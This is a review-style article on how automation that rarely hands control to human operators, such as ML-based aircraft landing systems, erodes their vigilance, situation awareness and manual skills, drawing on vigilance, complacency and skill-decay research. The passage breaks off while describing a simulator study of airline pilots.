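# How Rare Handovers from Automation Erode Operators' Vigilance and Manual Skill

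## Why a model that rarely hands over changes the person who takes over

A deferring model is a machine-learning system that can pass a case to a human operator instead of acting on it. Passing a case on is a deferral, and the moment the operator takes over the case, or the controls of the aircraft, is a handover. Coverage is the share of cases the model handles itself, and the deferral rate is the share it passes on, so a model with 99 percent coverage defers one case in a hundred. An operator who steps in that rarely gets far less practice than one who handles every case, and spends the rest of the time watching. If engineers set the deferral rate by asking whether the model or the operator is more likely to get a given case right, they overlook this effect. The operator who takes over may be worse at the job than the one whose accuracy they measured.

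Camera-based landing is an example from the flight deck. A camera films the runway during the approach, a neural network locates the runway in each image, and software works out the aircraft's position from that. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a runway detector and added three monitors, each of which can reject an image. The first checks that the aircraft is within the range of positions and attitudes for which engineers designed the detector. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation and similar properties with those of the training images. The third checks whether values inside the network differ from those that accompany correct detections. If a rejection means that the pilot lands by eye, the detector and its monitors together form a deferring model.

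The detector was wrong on about 20 percent of 2,212 synthetic test images. With all three monitors switched on, the system rejected about 41 percent of the images, leaving 59 percent availability, which Dario and colleagues consider too low for a safety-critical system. Most of those rejections were unnecessary, since the monitors rejected correct output on 31 percent of all images. About half of the detector's errors still got past all three monitors. The detector was small and the monitors were simple, so a certified product should do much better. But part of that improvement would come from removing false rejections, which would leave the pilot with fewer landings to fly.

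### The standard deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the rule that later work on deferral takes as its starting point. They split the system into a classifier *h*, which gives an answer, and a rejector *r*, which equals 1 when the system defers and 0 when it does not. Write *x* for what the model observes, *Y* for the correct answer and *M* for the operator's answer. The quantity to minimise is the error rate of the whole team, which counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the operator's mistakes on the cases it passes on:

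$$L(h,r) = P\big(h(x) \neq Y,\; r(x)=0\big) + P\big(M \neq Y,\; r(x)=1\big)$$

The best possible rejector then defers exactly when

$$P(M = Y \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_k P(Y = k \mid x)$$

The left side is the chance that the operator is right on a case that looks like *x*, and the right side is the chance that the model's best guess is right. If the pilot has a 94 percent chance of being right about a particular approach, the model defers when its own chance is 90 percent and carries on when it is 97 percent. The pilot can be more accurate than even a model that makes perfect use of its inputs, because the pilot may have information that the model lacks.

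Several variants share this form. To save the operator's time, a designer can add a penalty for deferring, so that the operator must be more likely than the model to be right by at least that margin. Chow's older rule for classifiers that may abstain uses one fixed number in place of the operator's accuracy, as *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) points out. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) derives a version for several operators, which compares the model with whichever operator is most likely to be right. A designer can also limit the deferral rate directly, without setting penalties. Researchers call this selective classification, though its usual form includes no operator.

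The comparison treats the operator's accuracy as fixed. Engineers estimate it from a sample of the operator's decisions, often collected before the model went into service, when the operator was still deciding every case. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) observe in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most earlier work takes the expert's reliability as constant, and they replace the fixed term with one that changes over time. Suppose the pilot in the example above was right 94 percent of the time when tested, but is right 88 percent of the time after a year of mostly watching. A rule that still uses the old figure will keep deferring approaches on which the model has a 90 percent chance of being right, although the model is now more likely than the pilot to be right on them. The formula also scores each case on its own, so it doesn't count the benefit of keeping the pilot in practice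 for later cases.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates learned deferral by several decades and deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts from the premise that a designer who sees the operator as unreliable will automate whatever can be automated. The operator is left to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Both jobs depend on abilities that people maintain by doing the work the designer has automated.

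Bainbridge begins with manual control. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. She argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, above all the judgement of how much to move a control and when, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may behave like a novice. Such an operator has to wait for feedback after each action, which makes it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy last correction.

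Knowledge also depends on use. People more easily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. Automation usually hands over control because something unusual has happened, so the operator who takes over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, and is likely to have neither. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person, may require "the greatest investment in human operator training".

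The reasoning about what monitoring leaves out is hard to fault, but the evidence behind it in 1983 was weaker. The comparison of smooth and oscillating control was between experienced and inexperienced operators, and it did not follow experts as their skills went unused. That a former expert ends up like a novice is therefore an inference, and how far and how fast this happens differs between skills and has to be measured. Her conclusion also applies only when the operator really has to take over. Where a plant can shut itself down cheaply, she recommends that it do so, which removes most of the difficulty, but an aircraft in flight does not have that option.

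In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument beyond control rooms to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks such as writing software. They argue that extended use of these agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. Their position paper gathers findings from other fields, so it is more a sign of how widely researchers now accept Bainbridge's reasoning than a new test of it.

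### Three losses on three time scales

Bainbridge's operator loses several things at once, and it helps to separate them by how long each takes to go.

Attention declines within minutes when little happens. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Responses may start to slow much sooner. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked twelve volunteers to supervise an autopilot on a simplified cockpit display, and varied the wait between events that needed a response from 8 to 92 seconds. The volunteers responded more slowly after longer waits, although their accuracy stayed at around 90 percent. The laboratory study was small, but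 it suggests that time since the last intervention matters separately from total time on watch.

Operators lose their knowledge of the current situation over the length of a flight or a watch. For Bainbridge, this knowledge includes predictions and half-made decisions about what the process will do next, as well as the latest instrument readings. Operators build it up by controlling the process. In the plants she describes, manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. An operator who lacks this knowledge because the automation has been doing the controlling is out of the loop. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* uses that phrase more broadly, for all the difficulties people have with highly automated systems.

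Skill decay is the loss of a learned ability through lack of use. It happens over months and affects both hands-on flying and the ability to work out what has failed.

Attention, grasp of the situation and manual skill also recover at different speeds. A loud alarm can restore attention almost at once. Rebuilding a picture of the situation takes minutes, which a pilot may not have. A pilot can't recover a lost skill between the alarm and the landing. Coverage also affects the three differently. A pilot's attention and grasp of the situation depend mostly on what has happened during that flight, so a pilot who has been flying by hand for the past half hour has both, whatever the coverage was last month. Skill depends on how much the pilot has practiced over the season. A measure that addresses one of these losses can leave the others unchanged.

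### Announced handovers and silent failures

Which loss does the most damage depends on whether the operator receives a warning. In an announced handover, the system signals the operator to take over. In a typical example from the driving-simulator study *Highly automated driving*, the automated car showed an alert on a side screen and played an audio prompt when it met a situation it could not manage, and the driver had eight seconds to regain control. In a silent failure there is no signal, and the operator has to notice the problem unaided. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, explain that a fault that stops the automation from driving safely can also stop it from checking its own performance. They expect silent failures to turn out worse than planned transfers, because such failures can come at any moment and may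 leave little time to act.

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam Schiphol when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, reduced power as if the aircraft were about to touch down (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). Dekker (2023), in a human factors report on the accident, found that the crew received no flag, light or warning about the altimeter fault, although they had noticed trouble with that altimeter earlier in the descent. The autopilot kept following the normal descent path to the runway. The throttles were at idle roughly a minute and a half before the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off at 460 feet (AeroSafety World, 2010). This was the crew's first unmistakable signal, but they had very little height left, and nine people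 died in the crash.

Learned models can fail in the same way as the autothrottle, which was not a learned model. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network that locates the corners of a runway and estimates the uncertainty of each location. They warn that such a network may make large errors with high confidence on images unlike its training data. As a safeguard, they check whether the predicted corners fit any possible position of the aircraft. This check reliably catches an error in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. But if the errors at all the corners shift together, the predicted corners still fit a possible but wrong position, and the check passes them.

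In an announced handover, then, lost attention matters less, because the alarm largely makes up for it. The result depends on how quickly the pilot can grasp the situation and how well the pilot can still fly. Eight seconds is very short compared with the quarter of an hour that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves, even if a road is easier to take in than a chemical plant. In a silent failure all three losses matter, and attention comes first, since a pilot who does not notice the failure will not take over at all. The pilot also needs situation knowledge, both to recognise that a reading is wrong for this stage of the flight and to decide what to do. An operator with excellent flying skills may therefore still do badly in a silent failure, and judging a system only by its announced handovers would not reveal this.

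### The cases that reach the operator

The cases a model hands over are usually harder than the ones it keeps because, other things being equal, the deferral rule hands over cases the model has a low chance of getting right. In Mozannar and Sontag's example of content moderation, an algorithm filters out the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and a team of people screens the rest.

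A case that is hard for the model is not necessarily hard for the pilot, though. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) argues that a good rule picks out cases whose ambiguity favours the expert. Glare on a camera lens, for example, might defeat a runway detector but hardly trouble a pilot. Real monitors also sort cases imperfectly. In the experiment by Dario and colleagues, the detector was wrong on only about 24 percent of the images that the three monitors rejected, compared with about 18 percent of those they let through. The monitor that looks inside the network did better by itself, with the detector wrong on about 38 percent of the images that monitor rejected.

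Still, the cases handed over tend to be difficult, which affects the operator in two ways. First, the job loses the easy cases on which people build and maintain a routine, and Bainbridge thought this loss could make the difficult parts even harder. Second, the operator's success rate becomes harder to interpret. A pilot whose skill has not changed will make more errors per case once the easy cases are gone, so a lower success rate after a model is introduced is not by itself evidence of skill decay.

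### A counting example

Practice disappears quickly as coverage rises. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a pilot flies 40 flights a month, the model hands over at most once per flight, and every flight has the same, independent chance of a handover. The pilot flies 240 flights in six months, and the chance that none of them includes a handover is the per-flight coverage raised to the power 240.

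| Coverage per flight | Handovers per month | Average time between handovers | Chance of none in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 2 weeks | near zero |
| 99% | 0.4 | 2.5 months | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 25 months | 79% |

Practice is proportional to the deferral rate, so coverage is a misleading measure of it. Raising coverage by less than one percentage point, from 99 to 99.9 percent, cuts the pilot's handovers by a factor of ten. At 95 percent, a pilot can expect about a dozen handovers in half a year. At 99.9 percent, about four pilots in five will have none in that time, and any that do occur will probably be difficult.

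The percentages can't be interpreted without knowing what counts as a case. If a flight contains 20 separate decisions and the model handles each with 99.9 percent coverage, then coverage per flight is only about 98 percent, and the pilot takes over nearly once a month. A supplier may well quote the figure per decision, or per image, while the pilot's practice depends on the figure per flight. It is also optimistic to assume that every pilot faces the same odds. Some will fly routes on which the model almost never defers, and for a given average coverage, that variation raises the share of pilots who go six months without taking over.

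## How attention falls while the model is working

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, wanted to know why radar operators missed more contacts late in a watch. In the test he published in 1948, people sat in front of a blank clock face while a pointer moved round it in small, regular steps. Now and then the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. People caught fewer of the double jumps as the two-hour test went on, and most of the decline came in the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events over time the vigilance decrement.

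Researchers still disagree about why attention falls. Casner and Schooler (2015) describe the main positions in *Vigilance impossible*. Many researchers hold that close watching is hard, stressful work that drains mental resources faster than they recover. Others hold that a dull task demands too little, so people's thoughts drift elsewhere, often without their noticing. A more recent account treats mind wandering as a way of allocating attention, in which people estimate how often the task will require their attention and, if they expect this to be seldom, turn it to something else.

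The explanations lead to different advice. If watching tires people, shorter watches and simpler displays should help. If underload is the cause, an extra task might help more than a rest. If operators budget their attention, the length of the watch matters less than what they have learned about the system. A pilot who knows the model almost never hands over has a reason to stop watching from the first minute.

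Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that attention may have biological limits that training and motivation cannot reliably override, though they grant that the evidence is not conclusive. They rely partly on a 2026 scoping review that found performance falling within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. Sharpe also led that review, so the two papers are not independent. They interpret the review's large effect sizes as showing that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. But those effect sizes are partial eta squared, which leaves out variation from other sources and so can be large even when time on task explains a modest share of the total.

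### Automation that fails at a steady rate

Automation gives people a reason not to look that Mackworth's watchers didn't have, because a machine is already doing the job. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of how this affects monitoring. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the gauges and corrected faults, and they had to catch any faults the routine missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed the same, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting far fewer of its misses than people with the variable one.

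*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The routine caught 14 of them at the high setting and 9 at the low setting, leaving the participant 2 or 7 to find, with ten seconds for each. After the fourth block, people whose routine varied were catching more than 80 percent of its misses, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Within the constant group, detection did not differ significantly between the high and low settings. The routine's constancy seems to have caused the poor detection, at least between 56 and 88 percent reliability. The researchers had predicted this, on the theory that people form a fixed view of a device early on if it always behaves the same way.

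The researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but never caught up with the variable group.

It is harder to say whether these people were complacent. Complacency means checking automation less often than its actual reliability warrants, and a detection rate doesn't measure checking. The 1992 instructions told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel while also supervising the routine, so anyone who obeyed would have missed something. Eye movements are better evidence of how often people check. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often when automation handled a task than when they did it by hand. But looking less is reasonable when a system is reliable, so researchers need a standard for how much looking is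 enough before they can call an operator complacent.

A routine that misses at least one fault in eight is also far less reliable than a certified flight system. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to such a system in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where people had only one failure to find.

Even a moderate fall in detection can matter a great deal. If the model fails silently on a share *f* of flights and the pilot notices a share *d* of those failures, the share of flights with an unnoticed failure is

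$$U = f\,(1-d)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot notices 83 percent of silent failures early in a watch and 58 percent late in it. The share missed rises from 17 to 42 percent, so engineers would have to cut the rate of silent failures by a factor of about two and a half to offset the drop in detection. A safety case that multiplied the model's failure rate by the miss rate of fresh, alert operators would underestimate unnoticed failures late in the watch by the same factor.

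### When watching is the only task

Parasuraman and his co-authors also ran their 1993 experiment without the steering and fuel tasks. People who had only the gauges to watch very efficiently detected what the routine missed, regardless of its reliability pattern. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

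This doesn't fit the underload explanation well, since people with nothing else to do should lose focus the most. It also seems to conflict with Mackworth's results, because his watchers had only one task and their performance still declined. Session length and signal difficulty may each explain some of the difference.

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had already looked for over-reliance in a two-hour session and found little. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft for two kinds of event. The first was easy to see: three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. The second was two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, which students could detect only by constantly comparing numbers. Half the students had a computer aid that announced the altitude matches, but it failed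 to announce two real conflicts, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed (two for each of 20 people), and students without it caught 36 of the same 40. The aided students were slower to catch the early failure, at 28.2 seconds against 14.1, but the difference on the late one was small and not significant. The gap narrowed with time, although Thackray and Touchstone had expected it to widen.

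Students did worse later in the watch, with or without the aid. All of them noticed the early conflict, but only 15 of the 20 aided students and 16 of the 20 unaided ones noticed the conflict in the last half hour. Unaided students also took longer to spot altitude matches in general, averaging 30.4 seconds in the second hour against 19.8 in the first, but they noticed the Xs as quickly at the end as at the beginning. Performance declined only on the demanding comparison, which fits the idea that watching is draining more closely than the idea that it is simply boring, although the students reported feeling both more tired and more bored.

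Thackray and Touchstone acknowledge limits to their null result on over-reliance. They had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and the students took this seriously. Each student saw only two failures, in one afternoon, with a system they had just started using. An operator who has worked with a dependable model for two years has had far more time to learn that checking rarely finds an error.

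On approach, the monitoring pilot also handles the radio, checklists and configuration changes, so the work resembles what the multitask groups were doing when they missed failures. Long cruise is closer to the radar task.

### Airline pilots on watch

Robert Mackie argued in 1987 that people outside the laboratory seldom sit and stare, and other researchers have since reported that experienced operators use their knowledge of the plant or procedure to compensate. Sharpe and colleagues accept that such factors change the size of the decrement. Casner and Schooler put sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot monitored three flight segments while a colleague flew, and had to make the standard callouts as the aircraft descended to its assigned altitudes.

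The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25 percent), and only one pilot made them all. They did no worse at the end of a segment than at the start. The segments averaged only 16.5 minutes, but people monitoring displays in laboratory studies often show most of their decline within 15 minutes.

Other duties explain part of the result. They kept interrupting the watch, so a long vigil never developed, but the interruptions also caused missed callouts. Pilots made 42 percent of the callouts that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, compared with 82 percent of the rest.

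About every two minutes an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36 percent of the answers were unrelated to the flight. Their minds wandered as much at the beginning of a segment as later on, which favours the budgeting account, in which the pilots already knew how often they would need to attend to the flight. Pilots reported off-task thoughts in about 10 percent of answers when they were busy with another duty and in about 43 percent when they were only monitoring.

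Responsibility for the flight may also matter. At the highest level of automation, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring were both effectively watching the autopilot, and they had similar amounts of free time. Yet off-task thoughts made up 21 percent of reports from pilots in the flying role and 41 percent from the same pilots in the monitoring role. If a deferring model turns the pilot flying into a second monitor, that pilot's rate of off-task thoughts could rise toward the monitoring rate.

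Mind wandering was associated with more missed callouts during arrivals but fewer during approaches. During arrivals, when one altitude followed another without a pause, pilots who reported off-task thoughts shortly after a callout was due had made 68 percent of those callouts, compared with 91 percent for pilots who were thinking about the flight. During approaches, which left gaps between callouts, the figures were 92 percent for pilots with off-task thoughts and 70 percent for those thinking about the flight. Pilots seem to have let their minds wander during the gaps. They could do this because they knew when the next callout was due, but operators get no such warning of a silent failure.

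The 25 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often pilots would miss a failing model. Altitude callouts are frequent and expected, and the pilots had been trained to make them. The regular questions may also have kept them more alert than a quiet flight would. The experiment is good evidence that skilled, motivated people miss routine things, but it only weakly indicates how attentive pilots are during hours of uneventful cruise.

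### Why rare events are harder to catch

During a long quiet spell, the operator also learns that nothing is likely to happen. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured how this expectation affects visual search, using pictures somewhat like those baggage screeners see. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did, as Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

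Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people had noticed many of the rare targets they missed but had answered too fast. They had 20 participants search for tools among other objects, and gave half of them a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without the key missed 10 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 31 percent when only 2 percent did. Those with the key missed 4 percent and 10 percent, and the increase was not significant. Much of the effect came from people pressing "absent" out of habit and realising a moment later that they were wrong.

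Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates the ability to see a target from the willingness to report one. Let *H* be the share of real targets that a person reports and *F* the share of empty pictures on which the person wrongly reports a target. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

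A high *d′* means that a person tells targets from non-targets well, and a high *c* means that the person needs strong evidence before saying "yes". Among Fleck and Mitroff's participants without the correction key, hits fell from 90 to 69 percent as tools became rare, and false alarms fell from 0.70 to 0.06 percent. These averages give a *d′* of about 3.7 in both conditions, while *c* rises from about 0.6 to 1.4, though the estimates are rough because there were very few false alarms. By this calculation, people could still tell tools from toys but had become much more reluctant to report a tool. Anyone assessing operators should therefore record false alarms along with misses, because an operator who no longer notices failures needs different help from one who notices them but is reluctant to report them.

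Experts show the effect in real work too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of research by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that experts missed 30 percent of cancers in normal clinical work and 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a comprehensive 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. They also point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while laboratory searchers take less than three seconds.

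How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time in 92 percent of cases, but items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time in only 27 percent. A pilot could quickly notice a model's common errors and still miss a type of error that appears once in several years.

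Mind wandering may explain much of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10 or 50 percent of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses of rare targets. Participants did 1,420 searches at home on their own computers, conditions likely to cause boredom. The researchers controlled how rare the targets were but not whose minds wandered, so the role of mind wandering is inferred statistically.

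The effect has been hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed remedies, including an imposed delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture the searcher hadn't looked at. In their experiments, adding displays with known targets helped, but mainly for targets that resembled the added ones.

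Search experiments are an imperfect model of monitoring. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in classic vigilance tasks soon vanish, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A failure on the flight deck resembles both, because the wrong reading may stay in view while the time left to act on it runs out. Before the 2013 crash at San Francisco, the falling airspeed remained in view, but none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

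### What an alarm changes

Most of these experiments tested silent failures, so their detection rates measure how often people notice a problem without an alert. These rates don't apply to handovers that the system announces.

The radar study's results were more encouraging when the aid raised an alert. Thackray and Touchstone's students found the two aircraft and pressed the button in 6.6 seconds on average, with no sign of slowing over two hours, although they were tired and bored by the end. However, the alert told them where to look and what they would find, so they only had to locate a pair of numbers. A pilot who is alerted that the model has stopped controlling the landing still has to work out where the aircraft is, why the model stopped and whether to continue.

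In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and measured how long they took to decide after it failed. Slow decisions were associated with poor situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working through problems to passively receiving answers. If so, a pilot can watch the displays conscientiously for an hour and still lose situation awareness, which an alarm won't restore.

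Short breaks from control may do little harm. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people perform a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to automation for ten, and then take it back. Their performance after they took it back was not significantly worse. But each automated group had only six people, and the researchers averaged performance over the full ten minutes. That average could hide a poor first half minute, which may be the part that matters on an approach.

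Sharpe and colleagues suggest designing the handover to bring people back gradually, for instance with a short machine-written summary of the situation. They know of no validated procedure of this kind in operational use.

A team that sets the deferral rate should estimate separately how often operators notice silent failures and how well they decide in the first moments after an announced handover. Deferring more often can turn some silent failures into announced handovers. The benefit is large if operators miss many silent failures, but deferring more often also causes more unnecessary handovers.

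### Signs that attention is slipping

Operators do very little during quiet spells, so their behaviour gives few signs of how attentive they are. The experiments suggest several things to watch.

| Sign | Evidence | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Slower responses to occasional events | Ficarella and colleagues' volunteers slowed after longer waits | Responses to obvious signals may not slow at all, as Thackray and Touchstone found |
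| Missed routine callouts | Pilots missed more of them during arrivals when their minds were wandering, according to Casner and Schooler | Interruptions cause many of the same misses |
| A change of pace in repetitive checks | Dewis and colleagues found slower "absent" answers during mind wandering, while Fleck and Mitroff found faster answers in the run-up to a miss | The change can go either way, so a single speed limit won't catch it |
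| Fewer looks at the raw instruments | Operators look at them less when automation does the task | Some reduction is reasonable with a reliable system |
| Changes in pupils, eye movements or brain activity | Pupil size tracks disengagement, and alpha waves in the electrical activity of the brain increase during mind wandering | Sharpe and colleagues know of no safety-critical field with validated standards for using such measures |

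All of these measures vary between people, so comparing operators with their own earlier records makes more sense than using a common threshold. Response times to events that occur anyway, such as radio calls and checklist items, are the easiest to collect.

Asking operators how they feel is a less useful way to measure attention. In the radar study, students rated their attentiveness at 6.8 out of 9 before the session and 5.2 after it, and their boredom ratings roughly doubled. But students with the computer aid gave much the same ratings as those without it, even though they took twice as long to notice the first conflict the aid missed. The students also thought the task was no harder at the end than at the beginning, although those without the aid had become much slower at spotting matching altitudes.

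## Which skills fade without use, and how fast

An alarm can bring back a pilot's attention, but it can't bring back a skill that has faded. How much skill remains at a handover depends on which skills the handover calls for, since some last much longer than others without use. A sensible first step is to write down everything the pilot has to do between the moment the model hands over and the moment the aircraft is safe, and to sort the items by the ability they depend on. For a landing model that hands over while the runway is still out of sight, the list might look like this:

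| Skill | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|
| Hand-eye control | Move the controls and set thrust to hold the path and the speed |
| Instrument scanning | Read attitude, speed, altitude and heading in turn, often enough to catch a drift |
| Navigation | Know where the aircraft is, what the chart requires next, and how to set up for it |
| Fault diagnosis | Recognise a wrong reading, compare it with other instruments and work out what has failed |

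Researchers often group control and scanning as hand-eye skills, and navigation and diagnosis as cognitive skills. The next step is to check how often the pilot still uses each skill elsewhere in the job, because decay estimates are most needed for skills the pilot no longer uses. A pilot who flies every takeoff by hand keeps practising control even if automation flies all the landings, but may go years without working out the aircraft's position from a chart.

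### Four months without flying

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, then tested them again after four months without any flying. Hand-eye skills that the pilots had learned thoroughly had declined surprisingly little. Cognitive skills, such as recalling the steps of a procedure and keeping track of which ones remain, had deteriorated significantly. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) summarises the resulting advice to regulators. Pilots need to learn hand-eye skills thoroughly and then practise them occasionally, but they need to practise cognitive skills more often, however well they first learned them. Licensing rules still allow a longer break from visual flying than from instrument flying.

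Every skill in the experiment went unused for the same four months, so unequal practice can't explain why some faded more than others, as it could in later studies of airline pilots. But airline pilots keep flying, and they still watch the automation do the tasks it has taken over from them. A single test at four months also can't show how the loss builds up.

### How the loss grows with time

To see how loss depends on the length of the gap, researchers pool many experiments in a meta-analysis. They put the results on a common scale by dividing the change in performance by the spread between people:

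$$d = \frac{\text{mean score after the gap} - \text{mean score at the end of training}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

If *d* is −1, the average person after the gap performs like someone who was at the 16th percentile when training ended.

The best-known meta-analysis, by Arthur and colleagues in 1998, combined 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reprints its results by length of time without practice. Tatel also repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, but included only skills that involve movement, leaving out tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. The table gives *d*, with the number of results in brackets.

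| Gap without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, movement skills scored on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 0.02 (3) | included in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
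| Over a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Arthur's 1998 figures show an irregular pattern of skill loss, although people usually cite them for a steady slide from no loss on the first day to a large loss after a year. People had lost more after two weeks than after two months, which makes no sense for a single skill. The likely reason is that experimenters used different tasks for different gaps. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less and only three from gaps of more than a year, so the evidence is thinnest for the long gaps that matter most for rare handovers.

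Tatel then added studies up to 2022 and treated the gap in months as a continuous variable. The loss in accuracy grew by about 0.08 standard deviations per month, reaching roughly 0.5 after three months, 0.7 after six and 1.2 after a year. Speed fell by about 0.06 standard deviations per month. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

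These averages are a weak guide to any particular skill. The length of time without practice explained only about 14 percent of the variation between studies of accuracy. Tatel's estimate of the remaining spread implies that after six months, a new task could plausibly show anything from a loss of two standard deviations to a gain of half a standard deviation. Real-world skills also faded more slowly than laboratory tasks, so a loss of 0.08 per month may be too pessimistic for a well-learned skill such as holding an approach path.

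It may be too optimistic for navigation and diagnosis. Tatel's analysis leaves out tasks with no movement, and much of diagnosing a fault is thinking. The two meta-analyses that looked at mental difficulty reached different results. Tatel found that people tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones, although several of these results were not significant. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers training relevant to workplaces, found more decay in tasks with greater cognitive demands. Complexity differs from cognitive demand, and the two analyses cover different mixes of tasks, so neither result establishes how fast a pilot forgets how to find a faulty instrument.

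A faded skill comes back quickly with practice. One early researcher learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested himself after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80. Tatel notes that people in early studies like this one had lost some of their skill but relearned it faster than they had first learned it. But a pilot who takes over at 1,000 feet can't practice first, so the first attempt after a gap is the one to measure. Tatel warns that many studies average several attempts, which mixes what people retained with what they relearned during the test.

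### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US carriers who had never stopped flying but had flown mostly with automation. These were probably the same pilots as in Casner and Schooler's monitoring experiment, since their number, aircraft type and experience match. In the simulator, each pilot did all the flying, while a second pilot carried out tasks on request but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

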